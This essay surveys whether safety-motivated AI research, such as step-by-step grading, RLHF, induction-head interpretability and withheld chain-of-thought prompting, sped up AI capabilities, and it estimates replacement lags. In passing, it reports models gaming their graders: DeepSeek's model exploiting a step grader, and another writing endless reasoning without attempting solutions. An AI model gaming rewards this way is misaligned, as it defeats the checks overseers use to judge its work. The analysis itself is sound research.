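Ought (2022), a research organisation that was building an AI research assistant, argued that a system judged by its results may learn to game the measure of those results. Supervisors who judge the system's reasoning instead don't need that measure. Ought also said this method could let AI do well at long tasks whose results nobody can observe yet. The method's supporters therefore expected it to add to what AI could do. Ought gave most of the credit for the underlying ideas to Christiano and to Jonathan Uesato of DeepMind.

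Later that year, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, including Geoffrey Irving, compared the two kinds of supervision on school mathematics in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They hoped that understandable reasoning would make it easier to catch a system that used deception to get good-looking results.

The researchers trained two kinds of checker for a 70-billion-parameter model. The outcome checker learned from 96 solutions per problem, each labelled by a program that compared its final answer with the correct one. For the step checker, people marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 labelled steps. In tests, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers used the checker's scores to choose which answer to submit.

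| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers, no checker | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| The same, with an outcome checker | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions, with an outcome checker | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating human solutions, with a step checker | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on the outcome checker's scores | 12.7% | 3.4% |
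| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on the step checker's scores | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The step checker made almost no difference to the number of right answers. The last column matters more for safety, and there the models trained only on final answers did much worse. Differences among the bottom four rows are too small to interpret, because raters often disagreed about whether a step was wrong. Uesato and his colleagues were surprised that the outcome checker had learned to spot bad steps. Its scores agreed better with people's marks for each step than with the final-answer labels it was trained on.

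OpenAI got a more striking result six months later with a stronger model, harder problems and about 800,000 step labels. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, trained a checker based on GPT-4 to estimate the chance that each step was correct, then multiplied these chances together:

**score of a solution = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ**

If the checker gives every step of a five-step solution a 95% chance of being correct, the solution scores 0.77, the product of those chances. If one step gets only 30%, the product falls to 0.24, so a single doubtful step is enough to give a solution a low score. To get more from the labellers' time, the team mostly showed them wrong solutions that the current checker had rated highly. In simulations with smaller models, choosing solutions in roughly this way made each label about as useful as 2.6 ordinary ones.

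With the step checker, the system solved 78.2% of a sample of competition problems, about six percentage points more than with an outcome checker. On 234 questions from recent exams, which GPT-4 could not have seen in training, it got 72.9% right with the step checker and 63.8% with the outcome checker. Because the two checkers had learned from different solutions, the team also trained small models on identical solutions, using the large step checker in place of human labellers. The models trained on step grades did better with every amount of data. Lightman and colleagues think Uesato's team saw no such advantage because it had too few step labels.

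"Let's Verify Step by Step" described its result as a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method, grading each step of reasoning, also performed better than grading only the final answer. The paper expressed hope that this would encourage companies to adopt the method. But its experiments measured only how many problems the system solved, so the gain in safety was argued for and not tested.

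The experiments also left open whether step grades were useful for training the model that writes the solutions. OpenAI's public announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), described a model trained by "rewarding each correct step of reasoning". But in the experiments, only the checker learned from the step grades. The model that wrote the solutions stayed fixed, and the checker picked the best of its attempts.

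Others would have developed the basic idea soon anyway. Uesato and colleagues compare their step checker with a similar one that another group published in June 2022, five months before their own paper. That group avoided human labels by having a program match the results of intermediate calculations. Uesato's version worked better, and OpenAI's needed a large labelling budget, so others might have taken longer to match the 2023 results.

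### Did it lead to reasoning models?

OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024, around the start of the speed-up that Epoch AI found. If step-by-step grading made o1 possible, it could be the most important technique in this history after the scaling of language models.

The overlap in personnel suggests a connection between the 2023 paper and o1. Hunter Lightman, the paper's first author, worked on o1. Ilya Sutskever, another of its authors, was among the leaders of the o1 project, according to TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you*. Daniel Selsam, who had helped prepare the mathematical text used to train the 2023 models, led a team whose work became part of the project. TechCrunch also reports that MathGen, the mathematics team Lightman joined in 2022, is considered instrumental to OpenAI's reasoning models.

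These people's comments about the method suggest the opposite. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Lightman recalled that a model trained with the new method scored higher in mathematics than "any of our bespoke systems". He did not list those systems, but the step checker was presumably one of them. If so, o1's method beat step-by-step grading and did not have to build on it.

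Giambattista Parascandolo, who also helped with the 2023 training text, gave a longer history in OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), a recorded talk. He began in 2021 by asking GPT-3 to think before answering. This helped, but the model could not sustain it for long, and it had few examples to imitate because people rarely write down their inner monologue. The eventual solution was to let the model develop its own way of reasoning through reinforcement learning, which is nearly the opposite of rewarding steps that people endorse. However, OpenAI has not published what it rewarded in o1's training, so step grades may still have played some part.

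DeepSeek did publish its method. For *R1-Zero*, the experimental first version of its reasoning model, the company rewarded only correct final answers and a required format, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training compared each answer with the rest of the group:

**advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ group's standard deviation**

Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Training makes everything in the right answers more likely, including any mistakes, and everything in the wrong ones less likely. This is crude, but it worked over many questions. The model's score on AIME, a hard math competition for American high-school students, rose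 from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had graded it for doing so.

DeepSeek had tried step-level reward models and dropped them. Outside well-structured mathematics, it was hard to define a step and harder to tell whether an intermediate step was right. AI labels were not reliable enough, and human labels were too expensive to collect at scale. The model being trained also learned to exploit the grader, which then needed retraining. DeepSeek's researchers accept that step graders are good at picking the best of several answers, which is how OpenAI used them in 2023. They also say their failure doesn't prove the approach can't work.

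R1 appeared four months after o1, so DeepSeek already knew that such a model was possible. It may also have trained its base model on o1's output. To test whether this mattered, the company applied the same training to a small mathematics model released the month before o1. That model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-trained version, so the method did not depend on copying o1's reasoning.

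Outcome-only training dates back to at least 2022, when Uesato's team tested a version borrowed from university work published earlier that year. It cut the error rate on school mathematics from 41.5% to 23.5%. By 2024, mainly the base model had changed. DeepSeek's first attempts, with general models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, and the large gains came only with models of 32 billion or more. This suggests that when reasoning models arrived depended more on scale than on the grading method.

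Step-by-step grading therefore probably accelerated reasoning models very little. It could have helped indirectly, by giving OpenAI's mathematics team data, experience and a success to show the company's leaders. If that brought o1 forward by three months, and a quarter of later progress depended on reasoning models, overall progress would be about three weeks ahead. Both numbers are guesses, and the first is generous. Lightman told TechCrunch that the team's early aim was to make models better at mathematical reasoning, which OpenAI would have wanted even without a safety motive.

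The 500 problems that the 2023 paper set aside for testing did spread widely. Other companies adopted them as a standard test called MATH-500, and DeepSeek reported that R1 solved 97.3% of them.

#### Step grades since 2025

Researchers have kept working on step graders because final answers give little information. A wrong answer to a long problem doesn't show where the reasoning failed, and a model that nearly always fails has few successes to learn from. *VeriGate* (2026) says step graders help with both problems, but warns against using them as the main reward because models learn to exploit the graders' flaws.

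*Stop Summation* (2025) reports that when researchers added up the grades for all the steps, the model learned to produce plenty of thinking and avoid attempting the solution. When they calculated the rewards another way, it wrote its whole answer as one step, which defeated the purpose of grading steps. Adding a reward for verified final answers helped, but a run that doubled the weight of the step grades still collapsed after 365 training steps.

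Other projects have removed the expensive human labels. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey, describes a system called PRIME that works out step-level rewards from final-answer labels alone. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains graders without known correct answers, and one version writes out its reasons before judging each step. By August 2026, according to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), researchers were also training graders with formal verification tools, which check logic mechanically, and using graders for AI agents that carry out tasks. It is often unclear whether an agent's individual action was right, so these graders estimate the action's value from how the task turned out.

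PRIME and the graders for agents keep the practical advantage of step grades by giving more detailed feedback, but they derive that feedback from outcomes. Ought argued that supervisors should not have to rely on outcomes at all, so as the technique spread, some of its users dropped the part that was supposed to make it safe.

### From induction heads to new architectures

Interpretability researchers usually study finished models, so their work can improve later models only if someone uses it to design or train them. The best-documented case began at Anthropic, where Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied how language models learn from text in their prompts (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). They wanted to reverse-engineer models partly to find and fix safety problems.

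Transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models, use components called attention heads to look back at earlier words. Some of these heads work together to continue patterns. If a text contains "Harry Potter", one head marks "Potter" as the word that followed "Harry". When "Harry" comes up again, a second head, called the induction head, finds that mark and makes "Potter" a more likely prediction. Models acquired induction heads early in training, at the same time as they suddenly became better at using context. The researchers showed that the heads caused much of this ability in small models, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

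Attention compares every word with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. State-space models instead keep a running summary of fixed size. They needed less computation on long texts but were worse at language, and *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) investigated why. It gave existing models two artificial tests. One, named after induction heads, required a model to recall what had followed a special symbol earlier in a sequence. The other, associative recall, required it to remember several pairs of symbols. An established state-space model scored 36% on the first and 86% on the second, while attention scored 100% on both.

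The team then designed a layer, H3, to recall and compare earlier items. It scored almost perfectly on both tests and came close to a transformer on ordinary text. A hybrid that kept two attention layers did better than a transformer of the same size.

In early 2023, Michael Poli and colleagues, including some of the H3 team, followed with Hyena, which generalised H3's design. They added harder tasks to the same kind of tests. In *Mamba* (2023), Albert Gu and Tri Dao, who had helped design H3, used an induction-heads test and a copying test to motivate their main idea, which was to make what the model keeps in its summary depend on the input. After training on sequences of 256 symbols, Mamba could do the induction task on sequences of a million symbols.

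Some commercial models now use Mamba layers. AI21 Labs released Jamba in 2024, with one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, and Nvidia and IBM released hybrids in 2025. The table separates the developers' statements about this chain from what others have to infer.

| Link | Basis |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's induction heads to H3's test | Stated: H3's designers cite the work and use the name |
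| The tests to H3's design | Stated: they built the layer for the abilities that the tests measure |
| H3 to Hyena and Mamba | Stated: both build on H3's design and use similar tests |
| Mamba to the hybrid models | Stated: the companies name Mamba as a component |
| Without Anthropic's work, these models would have come later | Inferred |

The last step in this argument is the weakest. Associative recall, the other test in the H3 paper, did not come from Anthropic. DeepMind researchers were using a version of it in 2014, and it exposed the same weakness as the induction test, though less starkly. State-space models also had a long history of their own, and Mamba's mechanism for selecting what to store resembles the gates in recurrent networks from the 1990s. Even if the induction test saved the designers six months, and 2% of progress in that time depended on layers of this kind, the gain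 would be under four days.

### Hendrycks and Christiano on side effects

In the discussion where he criticised the InstructGPT work, Hendrycks named interpretability as a safer choice. He could not think of a leading model that interpretability had made more accurate, and he had not heard of researchers getting useful ideas from it. Christiano thought its side effects were "often far from zero", especially when the work revealed what a model was really doing. Another participant predicted that interpretability would inspire better architectures, and linked to the H3 paper as an early sign.

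That prediction has held up reasonably well. Nvidia researchers tested hybrids in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) by training 8-billion-parameter models on the same data. The hybrid beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 percentage points on average, and the researchers expected it to generate text up to eight times faster. Models without attention still lagged at copying and at learning from examples in the prompt, the abilities that Anthropic had linked to induction heads.

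Hendrycks's statement about leading models also still holds, as far as public evidence shows. Nvidia's hybrid was far from the best model of its time, and the companies with the strongest models rarely disclose their designs. But Hendrycks counted efficiency and scalability as general capabilities, and those are the main reasons to use Mamba, so by his standard interpretability has had a capabilities externality.

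The evidence therefore supports Christiano on whether such side effects occur, and Hendrycks on how much they have mattered so far. One well-documented chain is not enough to support "often". Christiano himself told the participant who had linked to H3 that most clever ideas from safety researchers seemed irrelevant to AI progress, because the field gained more from spending money on larger models.

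## Ideas that were held back

When the discoverers of an idea keep it to themselves, others keep looking for it, and the replacement lag is the time until one of them publishes it. Some people who feared speeding up AI have held back ideas or products, giving us a few cases to check. These cases are messy, often because someone else was already talking openly about the same thing.

### Thinking in writing

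The main case is chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Without this, the model has to start its answer at once. With it, the model can read back its own intermediate results, much as a person uses scrap paper. Gwern Branwen, in *NN Inner Monologue*, explains the benefit with a toy calculation. If a problem has *n* steps and the model gets each one right with probability *P*, then:

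**chance of a right answer = Pⁿ**

On a five-step problem, a model that is 90% reliable at each step succeeds 59% of the time, and one that is 99% reliable succeeds 95% of the time. Gwern estimates that getting that improvement from size alone might take more than ten times the scale. At the growth rate used earlier for training compute, that much scaling would take about 20 months, though this applies only to problems of this kind.

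Gwern dates the discovery to July 2020 and credits early users of GPT-3, including players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game in which a language model writes the story. GPT-3 got most simple multiplication problems wrong when asked directly. Players found that they could get the right answer by inventing a scene in which a character worked through the problem step by step.

These users shared the trick openly. Enthusiasts discussed it widely, and Gwern featured it on his page about GPT-3. An early LessWrong post, *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, describes using AI Dungeon to make GPT-3 add up a list of numbers. The model first split the task into steps. Separate copies then carried out the steps, with one taking the next number and another keeping a running total. The writer called the idea unoriginal and thought anyone patient could reproduce the results in an hour.

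Ngo writes in *What just happened?* that, as he understands it, a researcher known as Janus knew about the technique more than a year before it became mainstream, but didn't publicise it widely because she was worried about accelerating capabilities. In the comments, a former member of OpenAI's reinforcement learning team says he had pushed hard for EleutherAI, a volunteer group that builds open language models, not to publicise it widely.

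| Date | Event | Months since July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | AI Dungeon players and other GPT-3 users find the trick | 0 |
| During 2021 | Parascandolo, at OpenAI, asks GPT-3 to think before answering | 6 to 17 |
| August 2021 | Daniel Kokotajlo publishes a scenario that predicts the technique's rise | 13 |
| November 2021 | A paper on "scratchpads" trains models to write down intermediate steps | 16 |
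| January 2022 | Google researchers publish the paper that names chain-of-thought prompting | 18 |
| May 2022 | A further paper shows that adding "Let's think step by step" is often enough | 22 |

The source for Kokotajlo's prediction is *AI 2027*, a later forecast that he co-wrote.

The lag from first use to the first papers was therefore 16 to 18 months. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* says the technique was known only to a small circle around AI Dungeon and puts the lag at "a few years", which is too long given these dates. Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, counts 19 months, but he starts from the publication of the GPT-3 paper.

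This is a long time for an idea that cost nothing to try and was never secret. The discussion under the LessWrong post suggests why. The post's writer said that finding the right prompts had been hard and that he had almost given up several times. A reader who pasted in a similar question got a useless answer. Another suspected that impressive demonstrations of GPT-3 would tend to be the ones where the human's contribution was hardest to see. A sceptical researcher could easily have thought that, in a long conversation with a game character, the person was solving the problem and GPT-3 was filling in the words. The papers reported scores on standard tests instead of such anecdotes. Google's largest model solved 18% of one set of school mathematics problems without worked solutions in its prompt, and 57% with them.

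So most of the lag was the time it took for a public idea to become credible, and it is hard to say how much restraint added to it. Janus and EleutherAI might have made the technique famous some months earlier by publicizing it, since they understood language models well and had an audience. But the commenter who argued for silence at EleutherAI is now unsure whether the silence made any difference, or whether he would argue for it again.

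#### What the delay was worth

Suppose 5% of progress in those 18 months would have depended on the technique if everyone had known about it from the start. By the basic formula, the delay would then have slowed AI progress by about four weeks. The 5% is a guess, and there are reasons to think the result is too high.

According to Gwern, the technique appears to work only in models with more than about 80 billion parameters. Until the spring of 2021, GPT-3 was the only ordinary language model of that size, so few developers could have used the idea. Because the technique is a prompt and works on existing models, anyone with access to GPT-3 could use it the day the papers came out, and much of the progress lost to the delay was recovered at once.

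A lasting effect would have to come from training. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* points out that laboratories began to fine-tune models on written reasoning once the technique was well known, and Gwern reports that this was standard by 2023 and brought large gains. An earlier start might have brought those gains forward, but it may not have brought forward the reasoning models. The January 2022 paper came out 32 months before OpenAI released o1, and DeepSeek's failures with small models suggest that reinforcement learning on reasoning had to wait for stronger base models.

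The delay also made it harder to know what AI could do. Matuschak observes that for a year and a half the public had been using a model much more capable than anyone had realised, which casts doubt on whether developers can reliably test a model's abilities before release. In the comments on Ngo's essay, Sam Marks of Anthropic calls it good fortune that today's models roughly narrate their thoughts in ordinary language, which people can easily monitor. Without the delay, safety researchers could have begun studying that text sooner.

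### Anthropic's unreleased assistant

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023) says that the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, because it didn't want to speed up AI. Anthropic generally didn't publish capabilities research, and it tried to be careful about demonstrating advanced abilities even when it didn't publish the methods. It began to deploy Claude when the gap between its model and the best public ones had narrowed.

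Companies tend to describe their own decisions favorably, and Anthropic wrote this account as it was bringing Claude to market. One commenter on Ngo's essay had heard the same story from several people, and from Dario Amodei in an interview, and wanted confirmation from someone with less of a stake. Christiano comes close to being that person, though he had worked with Anthropic's founders at OpenAI. He said Anthropic made the decision deliberately, despite believing that demonstrations would help it raise money.

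If spring means March to May, Anthropic had a trained assistant six to nine months before ChatGPT came out. It held a finished product back for less time than that, because a trained model still needs work before release. OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after training it, so ordinary preparation can take that long. If Claude would have needed three months of testing and engineering, restraint accounts for the other three to six months.

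If an earlier launch had set off the same boom that ChatGPT did, and a quarter of later progress depended on that boom (the guess used above for ChatGPT), AI would now be three to six weeks further ahead. This estimate is closer to a maximum than to a best guess, because a young company without Microsoft's computing power might not have been able to offer a free chatbot to millions of people, and Character.AI's free service opened in September 2022 without a comparable effect.

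The six to nine months are also a poor measure of how long an independent developer starting from nothing would have needed. Anthropic held back the product but published its training method in April 2022, a month after OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, and the two teams had learned that method in the same place. The gap shows how soon a developer with a similar background to Anthropic's would release something similar.

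Anthropic's policy of waiting until others had nearly caught up could delay the first release of a product only until its closest rival was ready, and that rival was willing to launch. Some commenters on Ngo's essay care more about who came first than about when. One thinks it fairly likely that Claude would have become the chatbot his grandmother uses if Anthropic had not waited, giving Anthropic more public influence and OpenAI less. That could matter a great deal, but it would change who leads the industry and affect the speed of progress only indirectly.

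### The scaling-laws paper

In *What just happened?*, Ngo originally contrasted Janus and others who had held back ideas with Dario Amodei. Ngo wrote that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back even the scaling laws paper, despite how likely it was to speed up AI. Ngo later withdrew the claim and linked to two pieces of evidence from the comments.

One commenter wrote that OpenAI had withheld the scaling laws from publication for about six months. Another had heard some years earlier, from a source he called well placed, that Amodei had opposed publishing the paper, and he asked whether Ngo knew otherwise. Ngo replied that he had no inside information and had inferred Amodei's attitude from his role as team lead and senior author. Ngo still found it odd that a paper would come out against the wishes of the person in charge, and suspected that the source had been too generous to Amodei, but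 he no longer thought his claim was strong enough to keep.

The six-month delay is easier to believe than Amodei's opposition. Anthropic says its future founders developed the scaling laws in 2019, which fits a footnote in which Kaplan and colleagues say they finished before Rosenfeld's paper appeared. The story about Amodei is second-hand and anonymous, but it fits Karen Hao's report that he wanted OpenAI to scale up quickly without releasing the results immediately.

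Neither comment explains why OpenAI waited. It may have feared speeding up AI progress. It was also about to spend heavily on larger models, and may not have wanted competitors to learn how well those models were likely to work. These motives are hard for outsiders to tell apart, and perhaps for insiders too. Marks writes that he has recently published less of his own work at Anthropic. He says some of the unpublished work is dull or closely tied to the company's private training methods. Some would make models more valuable, and to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who want to win commercially or who worry about speeding up competitors.

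The case is a weak test of replacement lag because others published the basic finding before OpenAI did. Withholding the paper kept back only OpenAI's additions to that finding.

Holding back the formulas also did nothing to slow OpenAI, which could use them to plan GPT-3 before other laboratories could read about them. Janus gave up the chance to benefit from an idea, whereas OpenAI kept the benefit for itself. This kind of secrecy may slow the field as a whole, but it widens the leader's advantage and could make rivals hurry once they notice.

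Amodei also held back an earlier argument for scaling. Ngo recalls a long, unpublished document from around 2018 that argued for a "big blob of compute". He names Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" and Gwern's "The Scaling Hypothesis" as the closest public equivalents. Sutton's appeared in March 2019, about a year later, and Gwern's in 2020. Ngo doesn't say why Amodei kept the document private.

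### What leaves no trace

These lags make replacement look faster than it is, because they all come from ideas that somebody else eventually published. Suppose safety researchers hold back ten ideas. Other people publish four of them, after a year on average, and never find the other six. Anyone who studies the four will report a lag of one year, although most of the ideas were never replaced.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on AI risk, may have such ideas. It adopted a policy of keeping its research private by default because it was concerned about advancing capabilities. Outsiders can't tell whether the policy delayed anything. If MIRI found something useful that nobody else has found since, the delay can't be measured because there is no date of rediscovery. The same goes for the capabilities research that Anthropic doesn't publish.

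But most ideas for improving AI fail when somebody tries them, and withholding a method that doesn't work delays nothing. People who kept quiet may also remember their early hunch as more complete than it was, once a rival has shown how to make it work. One participant in the discussion under Ngo's essay suggested publishing a hash of each withheld idea, a short code computed from the text. The hash doesn't reveal the idea, but its owner can later release the text to prove that it existed when the hash was published. Another participant had considered this and decided against it, because to show that he'd had a good version of an idea, he would have had to write it up in detail and perhaps run experiments, which was a lot of work for something he didn't intend to pursue. A third thought that having the idea was only a small part of the difficulty.

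Jan Kulveit, whose research group in Prague studies how AI systems and people interact, objects in the same discussion that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken". At a retreat in early 2023, his group discussed giving language models space to think, the software that would let them act as agents, and why they were still bad at long tasks. These looked like easy ways to advance capabilities, so the group wrote nothing about them and went back to theory. Kulveit thinks publishing would probably have made the group larger and its members better known. It had trouble keeping staff and raising money, at least until its funding improved in 2026. His account is too general to compare with the dates of later work, so it adds no lag to the list.

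The historical record may be biased in which people it covers, as well as which ideas. If researchers lose funding and reputation by holding back ideas, they are more likely to leave the field or stay obscure, and influential positions go to those who published. A history based on papers and prominent careers will then contain plenty of acceleration and very little of what safety-minded people prevented. Ngo replied that communities that do reward restraint would achieve more of what they want in the long run. Another commenter doubted that anyone could give credit for restraint fairly, since everybody can claim not to have done something, and proposed assigning blame for harmful work instead.

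## Would the techniques have arrived anyway?

People who defend safety-motivated work often say that somebody else would have done it. The table compares the cases so far. Its lags are estimates that assume safety-motivated researchers at every laboratory work on something unrelated while everyone else carries on. The exception is the lag for chain-of-thought prompting, which actually occurred, because ordinary users discovered the technique and some safety-minded people only kept quiet about it.

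| Technique | First safety-motivated paper | Nearest independent work | First known use by an unconnected laboratory | Replacement lag | Confidence in the lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, basic recipe for text | September 2019, OpenAI | September 2019, universities in Germany and Israel | March 2023, Baidu, in a full chatbot | About zero | High |
| RLHF, general assistant | March 2022, OpenAI | Google's LaMDA, January 2022, which used human ratings without reinforcement learning | March 2023, Baidu | 3 to 12 months | Low |
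| Scaling-law formulas | January 2020, OpenAI | 2017, Baidu; September 2019, a university group | 2021, judging by the sizes of other companies' models | Zero or less | High |
| Jump to GPT-3's size | May 2020, OpenAI | June 2020, Google's GShard, a translation system | April 2021, Huawei | 8 to 17 months | Low |
| AI feedback | December 2022, Anthropic | Late 2022, training on a model's own answers | September 2023, Google | 3 to 9 months | Medium |
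| Step-by-step grading | November 2022, DeepMind | June 2022, another group | By January 2025, DeepSeek, which dropped it | About zero for the idea, longer for OpenAI's large checker | High for the idea |
| Induction test for new model designs | 2022, Anthropic | 2014, a similar test at DeepMind | 2022, the designers of H3 | 0 to 6 months | Low |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | None; GPT-3 users found it in July 2020 | November 2021, the scratchpad paper | January 2022, Google | 16 to 18 months | High for the dates |

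The lag was short when a small team could test an idea with few resources and had an ordinary reason to try it. The German and Israeli group wanted better news summaries, and Baidu wanted to know how much data and computing power to buy. Neither had to believe that AI would soon become powerful, and both could measure success on systems they already had.

The general assistant, GPT-3 and chain-of-thought prompting took longer to replace, although none needed a deep scientific discovery. Several companies could have afforded a model of GPT-3's size, and chain-of-thought prompting was free. In each case, the benefit looked doubtful until somebody demonstrated it convincingly. Even Hassabis, whose company had helped invent RLHF, expected it to fail as a way of making a chatbot.

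Few people were willing to bet on such ideas. Ngo recalls in *What just happened?* that Shane Legg set up two teams at DeepMind, one for safety and a secretive one for building human-level AI, which some employees nicknamed the "danger team". Both had trouble recruiting. The second consisted mostly of engineers, because few research scientists wanted to work on human-level AI. In the comments, someone who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 describes months of internal advocacy before researchers could speak more freely about risks from AI. By this account, the resistance came from people in the middle layers of the company who did not realise human-level AI might be close. This is more evidence about public relations than about research, but it fits Ngo's recollection that few people at the company took human-level AI seriously.

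Ngo goes further. He thinks that people who reason clearly enough to take AI risk seriously can produce "orders of magnitude more capabilities progress" than equally clever mainstream researchers. The history of GPT-3 supports the weaker claim that safety-minded researchers were overrepresented among the early believers in scaling, but Sutskever and Radford believed in it too, for other reasons.

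The rows also depend on one another. OpenAI made InstructGPT from GPT-3, and chain-of-thought prompting works only in models of roughly that size, so a later GPT-3 would have delayed both. Adding the rows' lags would count some months twice.

### Commercial demand

A company selling a chatbot wants it to follow instructions and avoid embarrassing mistakes. Sam Marks of Anthropic writes in the discussion of *What just happened?* that many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment problems. He considers it basically inevitable that progress on alignment will speed up commercial use. Another commenter adds that a company can't deploy a model it can't align, so it loses the income and investment that would have paid for the next one.

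If so, companies had a strong reason to develop something like RLHF themselves, which would shorten the replacement lag. But the same fact raises the other number in the basic formula, because a method that removes an obstacle to selling AI may account for a large share of progress for as long as companies lack it. Commercial value therefore doesn't imply a small acceleration, though Marks notes that developers still compete mainly on how intelligent their models are.

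In *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve*, the AI safety company Conjecture doubts that demand would have produced the techniques quickly. It argues that markets become efficient only when well-informed people compete hard, and that before ChatGPT, few researchers worked at the frontier and they faced little market pressure. An improvement that seems obvious to one researcher may not be obvious to everyone.

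For the years up to 2022, the evidence mostly favours Conjecture's view. Google held back its fluent chatbot, and chain-of-thought prompting was public for over a year without attracting much attention. Development sped up once ChatGPT's success made the commercial value of chatbots clear. The argument that someone would have done the work anyway for the money is therefore much stronger for work from 2023 onwards than for the work that made RLHF and GPT-3 possible.

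Competition has become closer since then. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo's series, uses Epoch AI's index, which combines the results of many tests. On that index, Meta's Llama 3.1 was one point behind Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in July 2024. A year later, Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, matched OpenAI's o3. Yann LeCun, who founded Meta's AI laboratory, had never accepted the safety community's arguments.

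These companies built on methods that others had already developed, so their success doesn't show that they would have developed those methods on their own. But it does show that several well-funded teams now work close to the frontier, where they are likely to meet the same problems at about the same time. A safety team that withheld a commercially useful method today would probably delay its arrival by less than a team that did so in 2019.

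### Arriving anyway and arriving at the same time

One critic told Christiano that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, his work on it made no difference. Christiano rejected this argument, even though it would have helped his case. He replied that by the same reasoning, scaling up language models made no difference, since somebody would eventually have done that too. In his view, the main effect of most work in science and engineering is to make things happen sooner.

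The first essay in Ngo's series, also titled *What just happened?*, describes the mistake Christiano was avoiding, which Ngo calls "jumping down the slippery slope". People think an outcome is so inevitable that contributing to it hardly matters, and they end up as a significant force bringing it about. Even if a technique is certain to arrive, it doesn't follow that it will arrive by a particular date.

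Any estimate of the lag has to apply to a technique's benefits as well as to the acceleration it caused. Suppose RLHF would otherwise have arrived nine months later. Then its inventors brought commercial use forward by nine months and gave safety researchers nine extra months to study models trained with it. They can't claim credit for everything learned from RLHF since then while accepting blame for only nine months of acceleration. A participant in the discussion of *What just happened?* calls this "a kind of accounting fraud". Critics make the opposite mistake if they attribute the whole chatbot industry to RLHF but assume its benefits would have come anyway.

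### When "someone else" is also a safety researcher

Ngo argues in *What just happened?* that safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic advanced AI so much that "alignment research" and "capabilities research" became hard to tell apart. One of his examples is Anthropic's first paper, which presented a general-purpose assistant as a laboratory for alignment. In his reading, the company invented an assistant so that it would have something to make helpful, honest and harmless, rather than making an existing assistant safer.

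He complains that safety researchers set out to advance alignment faster than capabilities, did the reverse, and justified each step with a story about what would have happened without them. One of the most common stories was that someone else would do the work anyway, but that person was usually another safety researcher. He calls the habit of producing the opposite of one's stated goals "pessimization". He does not claim to know that the acceleration was bad for the world.

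In an extension of the earlier example of two safety teams, each team can be right that a technique would have arrived soon without its work, even though this isn't true of the two teams together. Suppose laboratories A and B each have safety researchers working on a technique that a quarter of progress depends on. A would finish in January and B in March, but nobody outside the safety community would finish it until March of the following year.

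| Who holds back | Technique arrives | Delay to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | January | None |
| Only A | March | 0.5 months |
| Only B | January | None |
| Both | March of the following year | 3.5 months |

Each laboratory also believes that having the technique for its own safety research would be worth speeding up AI by one month. A weighs that benefit against half a month of acceleration and goes ahead. B counts no acceleration against it and also goes ahead. Together they have accepted 3.5 months of acceleration for benefits they consider worth only two months. Both correctly predicted what the other would do, but by their own standards both would have been better off agreeing to stop.

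One way to divide the 3.5 months between the two laboratories is to average what each adds over the two possible orders of entering the field. A adds 3.5 months if it enters first and 0.5 if it enters second, for an average of two months. B adds three months if it enters first and nothing if it enters second, for an average of 1.5. These averages, which economists call Shapley values, always add up to the group's total, unlike the half a month and zero that the laboratories would calculate for themselves.

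Ngo follows the same logic when he suggests that people assume they are choosing on behalf of a much wider group, partly because others will copy them or reason the same way. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* had made a similar point in 2023, warning that small accelerations would quickly add up if every alignment researcher accepted the excuse.

A commenter who thinks safety-minded people should work at the leading laboratories argues that if all of them had refused 15 years ago, Google Brain, Facebook, Nvidia and university researchers would have carried on, and AI companies would now have no leaders who talk about the danger. Another participant noticed that the commenter had applied Ngo's own rule and reached the opposite conclusion. The commenter does, however, expect that progress would have been slower and less focused without safety-minded researchers.

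It is also unclear whether the group could have acted together. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* argues that safety-minded employees may have been too few. If they needed half of a laboratory's staff to win a dispute and had 5%, better norms would not have helped. By its count, they won only two of the major internal struggles at OpenAI. The paper suggests pledges that take effect once enough people have signed, which would let A and B stop together without either going first.

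But researchers don't need a majority to stop doing their own work. Whether their refusal delays a technique depends on how easily the company can give the job to somebody else. That was much harder in 2019 than it is now, because few people had trained large language models on human feedback.

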